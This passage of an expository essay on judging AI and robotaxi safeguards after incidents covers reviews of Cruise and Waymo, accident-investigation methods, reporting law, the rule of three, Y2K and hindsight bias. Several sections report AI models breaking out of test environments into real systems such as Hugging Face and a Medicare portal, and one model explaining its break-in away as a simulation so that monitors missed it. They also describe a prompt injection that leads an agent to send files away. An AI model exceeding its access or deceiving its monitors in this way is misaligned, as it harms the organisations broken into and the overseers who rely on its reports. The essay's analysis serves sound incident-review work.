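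Koopman also disputes how much the Nissan excuses the first impact. Citing Exponent's own report, he argues that the Cruise car would have missed the pedestrian if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. She was then about 21.5 feet ahead, and the car was doing 18.4 mph. If it could brake as hard as assumed earlier for Waymo's Santa Monica crash, it needed about 14 feet to stop. That left 7.5 feet, or just over a quarter of a second, for the brakes to take hold. A computer might react that quickly, though a human hardly could. The Cruise car sent its first braking command about half a second after she entered the lane.

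A driver who saw the Nissan hit the pedestrian and braked in response would have had much more time. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, and on the same assumptions, a driver who started braking within two seconds of that first collision would have stopped short of her. Exponent thought the car might not have avoided her even if its software had reacted to the first collision, which is hard to reconcile with these rough figures. It also doubted that a reasonable human would have had time, citing possible difficulties with surprise, glare and the pillar beside the windscreen. Those are reasons to excuse a person, but they apply much less to a car that had been tracking both the Nissan and the pedestrian.

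In its public summary, Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent had written only that the collision "may not have been avoidable". Cruise thus attributed the collision to the car's surroundings with certainty, although Exponent had left open whether the system could have avoided it.

### Waymo: too many questions at once

The Cruise car moved before remote staff could assess the situation. Some of Waymo's cars had the opposite problem on December 20, 2025, when they waited too long for a human to reply during a power cut that hit nearly a third of San Francisco. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

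Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but occasionally ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. On the day of a large power outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but many asked for confirmation at about the same time, and the backlog delayed the replies. Waymo had added these checks as a precaution when it first deployed its cars, and they had worked in smaller outages.

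Success in small outages is little evidence of how a system will handle large ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If 15 arrive each minute, the cars hardly have to wait. If the rate doubles to 30, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After ten minutes, 100 requests are waiting and a new one takes five minutes to reach the front, long enough for the waiting cars to block a street.

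Waymo wrote that the size of the outage and the number of dark lights were the main causes of the city's gridlock, and that its own delays added to the congestion in some cases. This is plausible, because dark lights can jam a city without any robotaxis, but it mostly explains why San Francisco's traffic stopped. Waymo's cars stopped for reasons that Waymo controlled. The confirmation procedure, the size of the fleet and the number of people answering requests were each at least as important as the power cut. Waymo's count of 7,000 crossings is also of little use without the number of cars that stalled. If only 1% of attempts to cross had ended in a long wait, about 70 junctions would still have been blocked.

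Waymo is now giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but the checks were a safeguard, and an evaluator would want to know how many of them had stopped a dangerous move. If hardly any had, Waymo is removing a source of delay with little added risk, but if many had, the next large outage could bring fewer stalled cars and more collisions.

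### Why reviews of the same event disagree

Investigators can always look for an earlier cause, and where they stop affects which repairs they suggest. Exponent traced the dragging to poor tracking, which led the software to misidentify the side of the impact. Koopman looked further back and asked why Cruise let a car move after a collision before anyone had checked the scene. He suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have influenced the design. He also thinks Cruise removed human safety drivers too early. These explanations are compatible, but they lead to different repairs: better collision detection, a rule that the car must wait, or a human safety driver.

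Investigators' methods also influence what they find. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel compared eight accident investigation manuals in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009). All eight used what they call complex linear models, in which several chains of causes and failed defences combine to produce an accident. The manuals generally directed investigators to examine people, technology, organisation and information. Investigators who follow such a manual will tend to find failures in a chain of causes and may overlook an accident in which every part worked as intended. Waymo's outage was close to that kind of accident, because the cars sent requests for help as designed and the staff answered as fast as they could.

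Lundberg and colleagues add that organisations usually fix the specific problems their investigators identify. A hazard nobody identified may then disappear only by luck, and only briefly. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, for example, a repair accidentally removed an unauthorised channel, which soon returned.

Who pays for a review can matter too. Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and GM. Bryant Walker Smith (2024), a law professor, points out that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but leaves out GM's. The firm didn't interview the regulators who had accused Cruise of misleading them. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and couldn't guarantee that the data were complete.

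Both reports found fault with Cruise. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and Exponent blamed the software for the dragging. The client's influence is easier to see in what the reviewers didn't examine. Quinn Emanuel left the safety of the cars to engineers, and Exponent's engineers didn't review Cruise's overall safety systems and culture, so neither report covered whether Cruise had been running its robotaxis safely.

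Public investigators aren't completely independent of the companies either. Under the NTSB's party system, manufacturers and operators help investigate accidents that involve their own products. The board says this lets it handle about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year. The companies know their equipment best, but they may also have to defend it in court. RAND's *Safety in the Skies*, a review that the board's chairman had requested, recommended strengthening the party process and expanding the board's statements of causation.

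### Doing without a root cause

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks searching for a root cause is a mistake. In her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), people, software, managers and regulators act as controllers that keep a system within safe limits. A controller needs a reasonably accurate picture of the system and feedback about its current state. Accidents happen when this control is inadequate, even if no part has failed.

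An investigator using Leveson's approach first identifies the hazard and the limits that should have prevented it, then draws the control structure. For each controller, the investigator asks what it did, what information it had, and why its action seemed right at the time. In the Waymo case, the cars controlled their own crossings, remote staff approved some of them, and managers set the number of cars and staff. The managers needed to know how fast requests would rise in a large outage. If they had seen only small outages, their understanding of the system was wrong, even though the software and the remote staff were working properly.

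*Learning from Cyber Incidents* gives a related reason to look at contributing factors. Engineers design highly reliable systems so that no single failure can bring them down. When such a system does fail, several things have usually gone wrong, so an investigator who names one root cause has probably left out the others.

Critics of STAMP mainly object that it takes a lot of time and training, and that its results can be hard to communicate. Underwood and Waterson (2014) tested the objection by analysing a train derailment at Grayrigg in England with STAMP, ATSB's model and AcciMap. They found that all three could take account of the wider system. The ideas of systems theory were clearest in STAMP, but the findings were more concise with the other two. NTSB's findings on the Washington collision also suggest that investigators can still name a probable cause while looking beyond the last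 people who could have prevented an accident.

STAMP also doesn't measure how much each control contributed, which makes it less useful for judging a safeguard. With hindsight, an investigator can nearly always find another control that could have been added. A report that lists thirty missing controls may be an excellent plan for improvement without showing whether the filter prevented anything. ATSB's categories are more useful for judging the filter because they separate factors that probably changed the outcome from those that might affect future incidents.

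### Investigating AI agents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts ideas from systems safety and divides the possible causes of an incident into three kinds. System factors come from how the developer built and trained the agent, such as dangerous material in its training data. Contextual factors come from the agent's surroundings, such as a web page containing hidden instructions. Cognitive factors are errors in how the agent handles a task, such as misunderstanding what the user asked for.

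Most incidents will probably involve more than one kind of cause. If hidden instructions on a web page lead an agent to send private files to a stranger, the page is a contextual factor, but a better-trained agent would have ignored the instructions. The Anthropic break-ins also had both kinds of cause, and Anthropic's first explanation put too much weight on the open connection. An investigator who finds a contextual factor should therefore also ask how a good agent would have behaved in the same context, as Exponent did when it compared the Cruise car with an attentive driver.

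Investigators need records to tell these factors apart. Ezell and colleagues want them to have access to the agent's activity logs, system documentation and information about its tools. Public incident reports seldom include an agent's written reasoning or browsing history. Without those records, an investigator might know that an agent sent the files but not whether it had read the hidden instructions first.

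GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, recommends that governments specify what data developers must preserve. It also recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent, because nobody can investigate a developer's system until they know whose agent was involved. Its other proposals include independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, protections on a trial basis for companies that report early and candidly, and follow-up to make sure developers fix what went wrong.

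The recommendation to report near misses is especially relevant to outside events, because whether a fault does any harm often depends on luck. Suppose a fault lets agents escape from their test environments 20 times a year, and one escape in 40 causes serious harm. A regulator that hears only about serious harm will wait two years, on average, for its first report. If it also hears about near misses, it will get about 20 reports in the first year. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* also counts an event as an incident if it could have caused harm.

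Near misses are hard to define. Every malware request that the filter blocks could have caused harm, but a regulator has no use for thousands of reports a day that the filter is working. A more practical rule would cover cases where a safeguard failed and only luck or the last remaining defence prevented harm.

### When does the law require a report?

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report such incidents without undue delay. Since the link can be indirect, a partner's mistake that came between the model and the harm doesn't by itself excuse a developer from reporting the incident.

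California's SB 53 has narrower definitions. They cover loss of control over a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury", and theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) if it results in death or injury. They also cover harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Unlike the but-for test, this standard may cover a model even if a rival's model would have served just as well.

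Only one of California's categories doesn't require actual harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It doesn't cover deception during a test designed to provoke it.

Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, which take effect at the beginning of 2027, shorten the 15 days to 72 hours but define a critical safety incident in essentially the same way. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met that definition.

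The obstacle has usually been the amount of harm, not the causal link. Nobody seriously doubts that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, yet GovAI notes that California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether EU rules required the company to report the incident. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidance isn't binding, and the break-in arguably didn't cause any of the harms listed in the Act.

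Whether a developer must report a fault can therefore depend on what its model happens to affect. The same escape might be reportable if the model shut down a hospital but not if it only copied files from a software company. The official record is therefore a poor guide to how often safeguards fail.

A legal duty to report also works badly if developers wait until they are sure of the cause. For high-risk AI systems, a separate category, the EU's Act requires providers to report an incident once they have established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and normally no later than 15 days after learning of it. One of OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian Medicare statistics portal. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month before telling the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared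 its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

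## How much does a good or bad outcome prove?

Often nobody runs a trial of a safeguard or investigates an incident, so the developer knows only whether something went wrong. How much that proves depends on what the safeguard faced, which an outside event can change completely.

### The rule of three

Suppose the misuse filter has faced 300 attempts to produce malware, and none did any harm. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of doing harm, the chance of getting through n of them without harm is

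(1 − p)ⁿ.

The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. Statisticians put the 95% upper limit on p at the value where a record this clean would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If 300 attempts produce no failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is 1%. Statisticians call this calculation, three divided by the number of attempts, the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it for surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when some surgeons were claiming that their keyhole operations had no complications. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the rule for series of more than 30 patients.

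The limit is roughly the highest harm rate that is plausible given the record, and the actual rate may be far lower. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to AI test suites and finds that after 520 prompts without a harmful answer, the harm rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.57%. At that rate, a model that received a million such prompts a day would give about 5,700 harmful answers.

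The rule also leaves out everything the developer knew beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should include that knowledge, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". Including it can help a developer with strong earlier evidence, but it also shows how little a short quiet period adds. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, recalls work with Bev Littlewood in 1993 on airliners, whose makers claimed less than one accident in a billion hours. Flying before certification added almost nothing to what the makers could already claim.

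### Demands, not days

The n in the rule counts demands, the occasions when a safeguard is called on to prevent harm. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) likewise uses the probability of failure per demand rather than per day.

If only three people tried to make malware during a quiet month, the filter faced three attempts, so n is 3, not 30. The approximation 3/n is too rough for so few attempts, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 63% on the filter's failure rate. An outside event can easily produce a month like this. If misusers leave for a rival's model, for example, the quiet days keep adding up while the attempts stop. During a surge of attacks, the filter faces many attempts in a short time, so one quiet week then may be better evidence than a quiet year without a surge.

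Even an attempt at misuse doesn't always test the filter. In the earlier example for the probability of necessity, 92% of attempts would have failed without a filter. If that is also true of these 300, only about 24 tested the filter, and its chance of failing when needed could be as high as 12%. The 1% limit on the chance of harm per attempt still holds, but only while most attackers remain incompetent.

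The demands also have to be independent. If one person pastes the same script into the model 300 times, the filter has passed something closer to one test than to 300. Salako and Zhao's model allows for this dependence with a separate probability of failure right after a previous failure.

Counting demands is harder for AI agents, which may need several steps to do harm. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four steps. Testers start the agent ten times at each step, and it fails all 40 times. The developer wants 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this record meets that standard for up to 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record meets it for only 10.

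The reason is that, if each step has the same very small chance p of succeeding, the chance of finishing within B attempts is about

Bp⁴ if the agent starts again after each failure, and

(Bp)⁴ / 24 if it keeps its progress.

For 100 attempts, the second figure is more than 40,000 times the first. An update that lets agents save their work between sessions could therefore make a clean record nearly useless as evidence, even if the agents were no better at any single step.

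### When conditions change

The rule of three assumes that future demands will resemble past ones. *Bellman Language Models (2026)* uses it to decide when an AI agent's developer has collected enough conversations, and warns that "when the mix of tasks changes, the count starts again."

The count of attempts without harm would have to restart when the criminal forum published its guide to disguising requests. If the filter then faced 30 disguised attempts, again without harm, the upper limit on the harm rate for disguised attempts would be about 10%. If half of all future attempts were disguised, the limit on the overall harm rate would be about 5%, not the 1% suggested by the earlier record.

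*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software (2026)* describes statistical methods that use a system's safe operation before a change to support claims about it afterwards, assuming the change was an improvement. That assumption may be reasonable when engineers have fixed a bug, but not when the change is that attackers have learned something.

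Self-driving cars are a well-known example of this problem. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three again, the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

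Fleets have grown far beyond what Kalra and Paddock assumed, and Waymo's cars alone had driven 271 million miles by June 2026. Derek Jones, a software researcher, called the 400-year figure "just silly", because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini answered that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company can prove before mass use, when it has only a few cars. Regulators still face that question with every new vehicle. Strigini accepts that the cars and their surroundings never stay the same that long, but thinks the calculation is useful because it describes the best possible case, in which every mile counts. If the miles are too few even then, the claim is certainly too strong.

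### Did the year 2000 repairs avert a disaster?

Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion to $500 billion on finding and repairing the fault, known as Y2K. On January 1, 2000, very little went wrong, and people have argued since about whether the repairs worked or the danger was imaginary.

*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, concludes that the spending on Y2K repairs was necessary. The Australian economist Quiggin, in *The Y2K scare* (2005), thinks most of it was wasted. He points out that people who recommended big repair programmes took little risk, since they could credit the repairs if nothing happened.

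Quiggin's best evidence is that the less prepared had no serious trouble. The British and American authorities had been so worried about unprepared countries that they warned travellers to avoid some of them. Yet Italy had no serious trouble, even though its official Y2K body didn't meet until February 1999 and Italians repaired only critical systems. The many small businesses and schools that had done little were also fine.

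But Italy is a poor comparison group because it benefited from other countries' repairs. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, explains that suppliers had already fixed products they sold worldwide, and that new tools had cut the cost of repairs from a dollar or two per line of code to a few pennies. The Senate committee adds that multinational companies repaired the systems in their foreign offices, and that late starters did more in the last two months of 1999 than anyone had realised.

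Italy also spent more than its reputation suggests. Thomas quotes estimates for 1999 of $195 per telephone line in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela, using telephone lines as a rough measure of how computerised each country was. By this measure, Italy spent about half as much as the United States. Comparing the two suggests that the second half of the American money bought little, but it can't show what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything.

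Quiggin replies that if a country could wait and copy, Australia should have done so. This is good advice for one country, but not every country could have followed it, because somebody had to write the tools first.

Tests provide more direct evidence than either side's comparison of countries. Some companies set their clocks forward to see what would fail. When Chrysler did this at a car plant in 1997, the security system wouldn't let anyone in or out. A Swedish nuclear reactor shut itself down in a similar test in 1998. But when Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers, it found that only 83 used dates, and about three of those (4%) had a fault. By late 1999, analysts had lowered the expected failure rate for chips built into equipment from 2–3% to 0.001%.

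Quiggin argues that the quiet year before the deadline should also have settled the matter. The consultancy Gartner had expected 35% of failures to occur in 1999, and nobody reported a critical one, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero. That is too confident. By the rule of three, if 35% of the failures were due and none appeared, the expected total could still be as high as 3/0.35, or about 8.6, with five or six of them still to come. The quiet year was strong evidence against hundreds of critical failures, but not against a handful, one of which could have been at a reactor.

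Most likely, repairs to critical systems prevented some serious failures, while much of the checking of ordinary equipment was unnecessary. Quiggin and Thomas are closer to this position than their tone suggests. Quiggin would have fixed most systems only after they failed, but makes an exception for a few that have to run continuously. Thomas, who led Deloitte's international Y2K business, admits that consultants and suppliers exaggerated the threat. Neither argument rests on the quiet New Year, which we would expect whether the repairs had worked or the threat had been small all along.

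### Would anyone have noticed?

More also went wrong at the New Year than official reports showed. The Senate committee found that 32 countries had reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. Deseret News reported that the committee's chairman, Bob Bennett, told the Senate that many people abroad were "simply embarrassed" and kept their problems to themselves.

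Some victims did not know they had been harmed. Thomas describes a British computer system, used in nine hospitals, that began to miscalculate pregnant women's ages in January 2000. More than 150 women got wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome, and some at high risk were told they needed no further testing. The mistake was discovered only because a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed that an unusually high number of babies had the condition.

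If observers notice only a fraction d of all harms, and they have noticed none in n demands, the upper limit becomes

3 / (n × d).

For the filter's 300 attempts, a developer that would hear about only a quarter of the harm has a limit of 4%, not 1%.

Anthropic had an apparently clean record of this kind until July 2026. It began searching its old cybersecurity tests only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found the three break-ins described earlier. The first dated from April (Willison, 2026), so nobody had noticed it for about three months.

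For that search, Anthropic had used an AI agent to look for runs with possible internet access, and the agent also missed a set of them that contained the fourth break-in, from January. Staff came across the set in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

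A rate of 3 in 481 million doesn't show that break-ins are almost impossible, because in most of those transcripts the model had no open connection or no reason to attack anything. It is more useful to ask whether the scan would have caught a fifth break-in. It caught all four known ones, but a scan that catches only 47% of incidents would still do that about 5% of the time. The four were also similar, since they all came from one partner's tests, and Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

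Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the break-in by Mythos 5 because they too treated its claims about a simulation as true. An unfamiliar incident might go undetected in the same way. The wider search is therefore good evidence that there weren't many more break-ins like the four, but much weaker evidence about harm that a model persuasively explains away.

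### What one harm proves

Suppose a reviewer is 70% sure that the filter is good. Over some period, harm has a 2% chance of occurring if the filter is good and an 8% chance if it is weak. Then harm occurs. By Bayes' rule, the reviewer's confidence that the filter is good should become

(0.70 × 0.02) / (0.70 × 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.08) = 0.014 / 0.038 ≈ 37%.

The reviewer's view of the filter has gone from probably good to probably weak, because the harm was four times as likely with a weak filter. A period without harm is almost as likely with a weak filter (92%) as with a good one (98%), so it would have raised the reviewer's confidence that the filter is good only from 70% to 71%. Twenty such periods in a row would raise it to 89%.

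Now add a power cut that has a 49% chance of causing harm by itself, whatever the filter does. The total chance of harm becomes about 50% with a good filter and 53% with a weak one. If harm occurs, the reviewer's confidence becomes

(0.70 × 0.50) / (0.70 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.53) = 0.350 / 0.509 ≈ 69%.

The damage to the victims may be identical, but it now provides almost no evidence about the filter. The reviewer should still check the logs for the source of the harm. If it came from a request that the filter examined and let through, the ratio goes back to four to one and confidence falls to 37% again.

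Outside events can also make a result more informative. Suppose a surge of skilled attacks raises the chance of harm to 10% with a good filter and 60% with a weak one. If a reviewer starts out 70% confident that the filter is good, harm would lower that confidence to 28%, and no harm would raise it to 84%. The attacks are informative because they test the filter, whereas a power cut would mostly add noise. So if a developer blames a failure on an unusually clever attack, that failure may be some of the best evidence against its filter.

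Readers can conclude little from a news report of one failure until they know how many chances there were for failure. A single harm can even be good news if a less safe model would probably have caused more. Kaur compares two possible harm rates for a model that answers 520 test prompts. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result favours the safer rate by about 14 to 1. One harmful answer still favours it by about 7 to 1, because a model with the 1% rate would probably have given about five. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result favours the safer rate by only 1.3 to 1, and one harmful answer favours the worse rate by 1.5 to 1.

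### How the result distorts judgement

These calculations require the chances as they looked before the event, which people are bad at recovering afterwards. If seeing the harm leads the reviewer to think that a weak filter had a 20% chance of causing it, rather than 8%, the reviewer's confidence in the filter falls to 19% instead of 37%.

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect, now called hindsight bias, in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*. Students read a short account of the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group didn't know the outcome. Fischhoff told each of the other groups that a different one of the four had occurred.

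| Outcome | Average estimate without knowing the result | Average estimate when told this was the result |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Each of the four outcomes seemed much more likely to people who thought it had happened, even though three of them hadn't. Fischhoff then asked other people to answer as if they didn't know the result, and they couldn't. In *Retrospective and Prospective Hindsight Bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and found the bias again.

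An investigator who thinks a power cut was an obvious risk may be making the same mistake. Asking the investigator to ignore the result is unlikely to help much. It would be better to ask several engineers who haven't heard about the accident what could go wrong with the system, and count how many mention a power cut.

Results affect how people judge a decision even when they know the odds, so hindsight can't be the only problem. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles. In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients but would relieve the man's pain and probably lengthen his life. The students had all the information the doctor had. They still rated such decisions as better when the outcome was good, and many did so despite agreeing that the outcome shouldn't count.

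Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the first of Baron and Hershey's five experiments with 692 people online. The difference in ratings between success and failure was about three quarters of a standard deviation, larger than in the original. It appeared even among participants who said outcomes shouldn't affect the rating.

People tend to mistake near misses for successes. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate a manager who had cut corners on a space mission. The mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and escaped failure only by luck in a third. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the success, and much lower after the failure.

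This can encourage people to take more risks. *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, 2011) describes another experiment, in which participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm with a 40% chance of wrecking its wheels. Of those who knew the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed, 75% chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

Some of that difference could be reasonable. Suppose a participant suspects that the engineers exaggerated, and thinks a 40% risk and a 5% risk are equally likely. Three safe trips would rightly lower the expected risk from 22.5% to 12%. But a participant who believes the 40% figure learns nothing about the risk from earlier safe trips. Dillon and Tinsley considered Bayesian updating as an explanation and concluded that people mainly felt safer, without good grounds to think the odds had changed.

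Anthropic's first account of its break-ins presented the research model's decision to stop as reassuring, but later replays showed that it was mostly luck. How a reviewer describes such an event may affect how careful people are afterwards. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people became more complacent when a near miss seemed to show that a system could cope, but more careful when they saw how nearly it had ended in disaster. A reviewer could describe the same run by saying that the model stopped by itself, or that it was inside a real company's systems and usually carries on.

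### Is it fair to blame people for bad luck?

Philosophers call part of this problem "moral luck", a term Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel introduced in a pair of papers in 1976. In one of Nagel's examples, a drunk driver swerves onto the pavement. He is guilty of drunk driving even if nobody is there, but most people blame him far more if he kills someone, although he drove no worse. Nagel thought we are committed both to judging people only for what they control and to blaming the driver more when he kills someone, and he saw no way to reconcile the two.

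A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own will feel something that a bystander doesn't, which Williams called agent-regret. We would try to console him, but we would think less of him if he didn't feel it. Similarly, a developer whose filter fails may owe the victims an explanation, an apology and help even if it took every reasonable precaution.

Experiments suggest that hindsight explains much of Nagel's puzzle. In Kneer and Machery's *No Luck for Moral Luck* (2019), the great majority of participants who read about both a lucky and an unlucky person judged the two equally blameworthy. When separate groups each read about only one of them, the unlucky person got more blame. Participants who knew about the harm thought it had been more probable, and therefore that the person had been more negligent. Even when participants compared the two people directly, though, many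 wanted to punish the unlucky one more.

A review panel can borrow the side-by-side method by writing its verdict on the decision to deploy, then asking whether it would have written the same verdict if nobody had been hurt. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame would be the same in both cases, because it depends on what a person expected beforehand.

There is still a good case for holding developers accountable for results as well as process. Unlike the students in Baron and Hershey's experiments, who knew everything relevant, real reviewers almost always see only part of what a developer did, and a bad result is evidence about the rest. If a harm was four times as likely with a weak filter as with a strong one, its occurrence should make reviewers look harder at the tests.

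Judging only the process also rewards developers for producing documents. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for precautions no regulator has thought of. If a careful company pays nothing, the victims bear the whole loss from a risk the company chose to take and hoped to profit from.

In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be held accountable for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither. The accuracy group made better forecasts than the reasoning group, and the gap grew over time, but the reasoning group shared more useful knowledge with others. People held accountable for both were more accurate than the reasoning group and shared more than the accuracy group.

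Unlike forecasters, developers of safeguards against rare disasters don't get many results within a few months. If a weak filter has an 8% chance of causing harm each year, its developer has about a 19% chance of getting through 20 years without any. Results alone would make that developer look excellent. For such risks, regulators have to rely mostly on the developer's process and on tests that deliberately create the conditions the safeguard must handle.

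Outside events also weaken the incentive to improve when developers are judged by results. Suppose a regulator fines a developer $10 million whenever harm occurs. Ordinarily, the chance of harm is 2% with a good filter and 8% with a weak one, so the expected fines are $200,000 and $800,000, and improving the filter saves $600,000. With the power cut, the expected fines are $5 million and $5.3 million, and the improvement saves only $300,000. A fine that large might be a fair way to compensate victims if the developer was also responsible for the power supply, but as a judgement on the filter, it would almost entirely penalise the developer for bad luck.

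## What should be recorded before deployment to make a later verdict possible?

The misuse filter's developer should write down before launch how likely it thinks a harm or a quiet month is, because hindsight bias can distort estimates made later. Other methods also need preparation. For example, a developer that gives every account the filter on the same day can't create a random comparison group a month later.

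The developer should first record a prediction specific enough to turn out wrong, such as that the filter will prevent at least half of all misuse incidents in ordinary conditions. It should also define the effect it will measure, including how it will treat a surge. Finally, it should decide what to log and randomly choose which accounts get the filter first.

To replay one of the filter's decisions, an investigator needs the request and the conversation before it, the versions of the model and the filter, the filter's score, and the blocking cut-off at the time. If the model was acting as an agent, the log also has to include everything the agent's tools returned. Otherwise the replay has to use made-up results, like those another Claude model wrote for Anthropic's replays.

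The logs also need accurate times, which may be the only way to tell whether an outage or the filter stopped a request. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* reports a warning from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that a fully connected log can still be useless if it arrives late, lacks key details or has unreliable timestamps. Logging should also run separately from the safeguard, unlike the logging on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

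### Watching the assumptions

Many assumptions in a safety case are about what happens after launch, so somebody has to keep checking them. UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, requires companies to do this with safety performance indicators. Each indicator has a measurement and a threshold, and tests a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is wrong, even if nobody has been hurt.

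Suppose a carmaker claims that its cameras miss at most one pedestrian in 1,000, and relies on radar to detect the ones they miss. If the cameras miss five in 1,000, the claim is false, even if the radar prevented every collision. The carmaker has learned about the weakness before the radar fails too.

In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), Koopman explains why an indicator must be tied to a claim. Under a looser definition, people tended to include any measure of performance, such as how smoothly a car takes corners, which matters to passengers but may have little to do with crashes. He distinguishes leading measures, such as pedestrians missed by a single sensor, from lagging ones, such as collisions. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues note in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) that UL 4600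 doesn't allow a company to rely on lagging indicators alone.

The rule that a breach disproves the claim is too strict when the measurement varies by chance. Suppose the developer claims that the filter blocks 95% of plainly worded malware requests in English, and staff test it with 100 new requests every week. Even if the filter blocks exactly 95% on average, more than five requests will get through in about 38% of weeks. If staff raise the alarm only when ten or more get through, false alarms fall to about 3% of weeks, though there is still a 77% chance of at least one in a year. Staff can identify most false alarms by testing another 100 requests before they do anything drastic. The higher threshold would still catch a serious decline, because a filter that missed 15% of requests would reach it in about 94% of weeks.

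After a real breach, a robotaxi company might slow its cars, keep them out of some areas or ground the whole fleet. The filter's developer could stop opening new accounts or suspend the model's coding features while engineers look for the cause.

The absence of a breach proves much less. Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim can be false while its indicator looks fine, and that a large safety case has too many claims for each to have an indicator. They propose "meta-SPIs", which monitor the indicators themselves. One goes off when harm occurs without an earlier breach of any lower-level indicator.

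### Recorded doubts and updated cases

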